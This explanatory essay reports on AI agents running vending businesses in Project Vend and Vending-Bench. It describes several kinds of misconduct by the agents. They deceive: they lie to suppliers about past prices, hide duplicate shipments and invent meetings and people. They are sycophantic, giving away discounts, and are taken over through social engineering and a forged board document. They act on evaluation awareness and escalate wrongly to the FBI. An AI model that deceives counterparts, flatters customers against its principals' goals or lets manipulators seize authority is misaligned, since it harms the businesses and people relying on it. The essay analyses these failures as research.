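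Claudius therefore started with more of its problem already formulated than the bakery manager had. The goal was profit, the balance measured success, and the tools determined most of what it could do. It still had to find out what people wanted and what to charge them. Some of what it had learned about its situation was false. Its emails never left the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it.

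Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also set up a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

### Metal cubes below cost

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others began to order metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold many for less than it had paid. Buying a large batch of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

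Claudius left one relevant fact out of its frame, the cost of a cube. It could have looked this up at any time, so the failure resembles the car wash question, where models had the fact they needed but did not use it. Claudius also made the opposite mistake, passing up a profitable sale. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

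Claudius also kept a bad price when it had the relevant fact. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it left the price unchanged after a customer pointed this out.

### A discount for nearly everyone

Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other people then used the codes to lower prices Claudius had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off until one said that they made up 99% of its customers.

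A discount that 99% of customers get is effectively a price cut. A shop that takes 25% off has to mark up its goods by a third to break even, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. A drink that costs the shop $2.00 and is priced at $2.50 brings in only $1.88 after the discount. Claudius called the employee's remark an excellent point and later announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

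Claudius's instructions gave it the right goal, but it tried to please whoever was writing to it instead. Anthropic suspects that this came from the model's training as a helpful assistant. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says he had wanted Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might stock a product once five other people had asked for it.

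The claim that models can only handle problems already formulated for them doesn't describe this failure well. Claudius's instructions had stated the goal from the first day, and a customer had explained what the discount meant, but the improvement lasted only days. Claudius was given a formulation of the problem and didn't keep to it, which can't happen on a task that ends after one answer.

### The blue blazer

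On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

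Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting with the security team that had never happened. According to the notes, someone had modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

Claudius was wrong about a basic fact about itself, and therefore about which actions it could take, since it offered deliveries it could not make. Its instructions described it as a digital agent, so it again had the correct information. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but mentions that Claudius had discovered some of the real deceptions in the set-up, such as the use of Slack where the instructions described email.

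Claudius recovered, which Dennett's script-based programs could not do, but it relied on a false story to do so. That is risky for an agent that relies on notes, because it may later treat an invented meeting as part of the record.

### What people added in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

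The people running the project had meanwhile added a good deal of structure:

| Addition | What it contributed to the frame |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory | The fact that Claudius had failed to look up |
| A rule to check prices and delivery times before quoting | A routine for finding relevant facts |
| A database of customers, suppliers and orders | A more reliable record of past facts |
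| Links for collecting payment before ordering | A safer action |
| Sales targets from a supervising agent | A nearer test of success |

Anthropic ranks the rule about checking among its most effective changes. Under it, Claudius quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to bureaucracy, which preserves what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, partly because Andon Labs could now engrave them itself with a laser etching machine.

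It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from this structure, because the models, tools and instructions changed over the same months. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The visible purchase cost and the checking rule probably account for much of the drop in sales below cost, because they directly address that mistake. Researchers could measure their effect by running Sonnet 3.7 with the second set of tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the first.

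### A supervisor with the same blind spots

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was meant to make Claudius give more weight to money. It set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. In one message it praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and reported that the shop had taken $2,649.20 of a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

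After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

Giving fewer discounts may save a shop little if refunds rise. Suppose a shop sells everything for $4 and, in one month, gives 100 discounts of 25% and ten full refunds. It gives up $100 in discounts and $40 in refunds, or $140 in total. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds rise to 30, it gives up $20 and $120, which is still $140. Anthropic suspects that its own shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

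One reason is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Latent Space that Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation, Seymour would make an exception, and the two would drift towards the same view. Some nights they kept messaging each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Neither agent objected when an engineer asked to lock in a January price for a large amount of onions. Seymour had found suppliers charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop and the engineer would settle the difference between $0.65 and the January price. At $0.80, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. If both prices were equally likely, the shop would earn nothing on average, although Seymour had required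 a margin of at least 50%.

Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the deal. Overlooking an obscure law was excusable, but the agents already had the figures that showed the contract was a poor one. Their main fault was that they never checked whether it would help them make a profit.

The agents also had trouble judging who had authority over them, so rules that worked with honest customers weren't enough. When Claudius organised a vote on a name for the new CEO, a customer persuaded it that he had been elected CEO himself. Wall Street Journal reporters tested a version with both a shopkeeper and a CEO agent. It started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters also used a forged board document to strip the CEO of its powers, after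 which everything was free.

### The shop in 2026

Backlund told Latent Space that by mid-2026 the shop was running on the latest Sonnet model. Claudius handled daily requests and quoted too-low prices less often, so it needed less supervision. Seymour worked on new projects, such as a mystery box. The agents could now also buy from Amazon. In one case, Seymour ordered Claudius to let Seymour handle a purchase, but Claudius had already started paying and read the message too late.

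In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, a Fortune report by Lichtenberg (2026), Petersson said that after a year he didn't think people could do much better than the office machine. He gave no accounts to support this, and his company sells such systems. He also admitted that the agents do worse as a business gets more complicated.

About 25 Fortune staff members asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused a forged request on hotel letterhead, a clear improvement on the Wall Street Journal's machine. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, and ended up ordering everything the night before. The task was clear, so Vendo's difficulty was keeping accurate records when the situation changed faster than it could follow.

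Andon Labs has also opened a full store in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna hired two people. A local reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius had an office full of people who enjoyed writing to it, but a store has to attract passers-by who have no interest in AI.

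### The simulated version

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs released in February 2025. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email and moves goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or close down, and customers may demand refunds.

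A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the average bank balance at the end of several runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results for September, here from lowest to highest:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
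| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Every model gets the same instructions and tools, so the differences come from the models. Grok's rise from $35 to $10,537 shows that newer models can earn far more without any extra structure, so better models probably also helped Project Vend. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, but Astra earned only about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation, not the score of a person who played the whole year.

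### How long runs go wrong

The best-known failure happened in the first version of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up on the business and declared it closed to save the remaining money. But the simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account. The model reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. It got no answer because the simulation wasn't programmed to give one, and its messages became more and more frantic.

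The model had assumed an action existed when it did not, then mistook the evidence against that assumption for theft. Each new charge added another apparent crime to its history. Backlund told Latent Space that very full histories derailed models before developers trained them for long tasks, and that current models always last the full year. According to Andon Labs, the best ones use their tools at a steady rate and get good prices from suppliers.

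Many of the remaining faults concern how the models treat suppliers and customers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, which the supplier then matched. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. Both models refused customers refunds.

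These models have the opposite fault to Claudius, which gave too much away. Their instructions state that the final balance is the only measure of success, and they take this literally. A human manager given the same instructions would assume that honesty and the law still applied, just as most people assume they must bring the car to the car wash. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so success did not require lying.

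### What the simulation leaves out

The first version of Project Vend used nearly the same code as Vending-Bench, but with real sales instead of simulated ones. Its designers expected Claudius to study which snacks sold well and try out new ones. Instead, most of the activity came from people asking for strange things on Slack. Backlund told Latent Space, "Humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they behave unlike anything in the simulation.

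In the simulation, programmers have written every kind of event in advance. A supplier may go out of business, but nobody proposes an onion contract or uses a vote on a name to seize control. The goal also stays the same all year. In the office, customers kept inventing new kinds of requests, and Claudius had to decide whether each one was an opportunity, a joke or an attempt to cheat it.

Both versions still give the model a business to run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead has models think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. On 5 December 2026, it listed 15 businesses, including one that sold funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and none had made a profit. This is an early result, and new businesses often lose money at first. The benchmark is still the closest test so far of whether a model can come up with a profitable idea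 that nobody has suggested, as the bakery manager did with her stall.

### Recognising a test

Claude Fable 5.2 did best on Epoch's tasks but came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It had identified the benchmark and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it negotiated weakly.

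Fable was right that it was being tested and that the simulation contains dishonest suppliers. But a shopkeeper still needs a new supplier when one closes, whether or not somebody arranged the closure. Fable's suspicion may not explain its low rank, since Fable 5.1 also did poorly in September.

Such suspicion is common in Anthropic's recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures from an automated audit. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. Without that information, a good or bad result in a simulated shop is an uncertain guide to what the same model would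 do in a real one.

A test can also have real consequences. Suppose a model in an evaluation has access to the live internet and submits an invented report through a public office's website because it assumes the site is part of the test. If its instructions prohibited submitting anything, it would have violated them. It would also have misjudged its situation, correctly believing it was in an evaluation but wrongly assuming that its actions could not affect anyone outside it.
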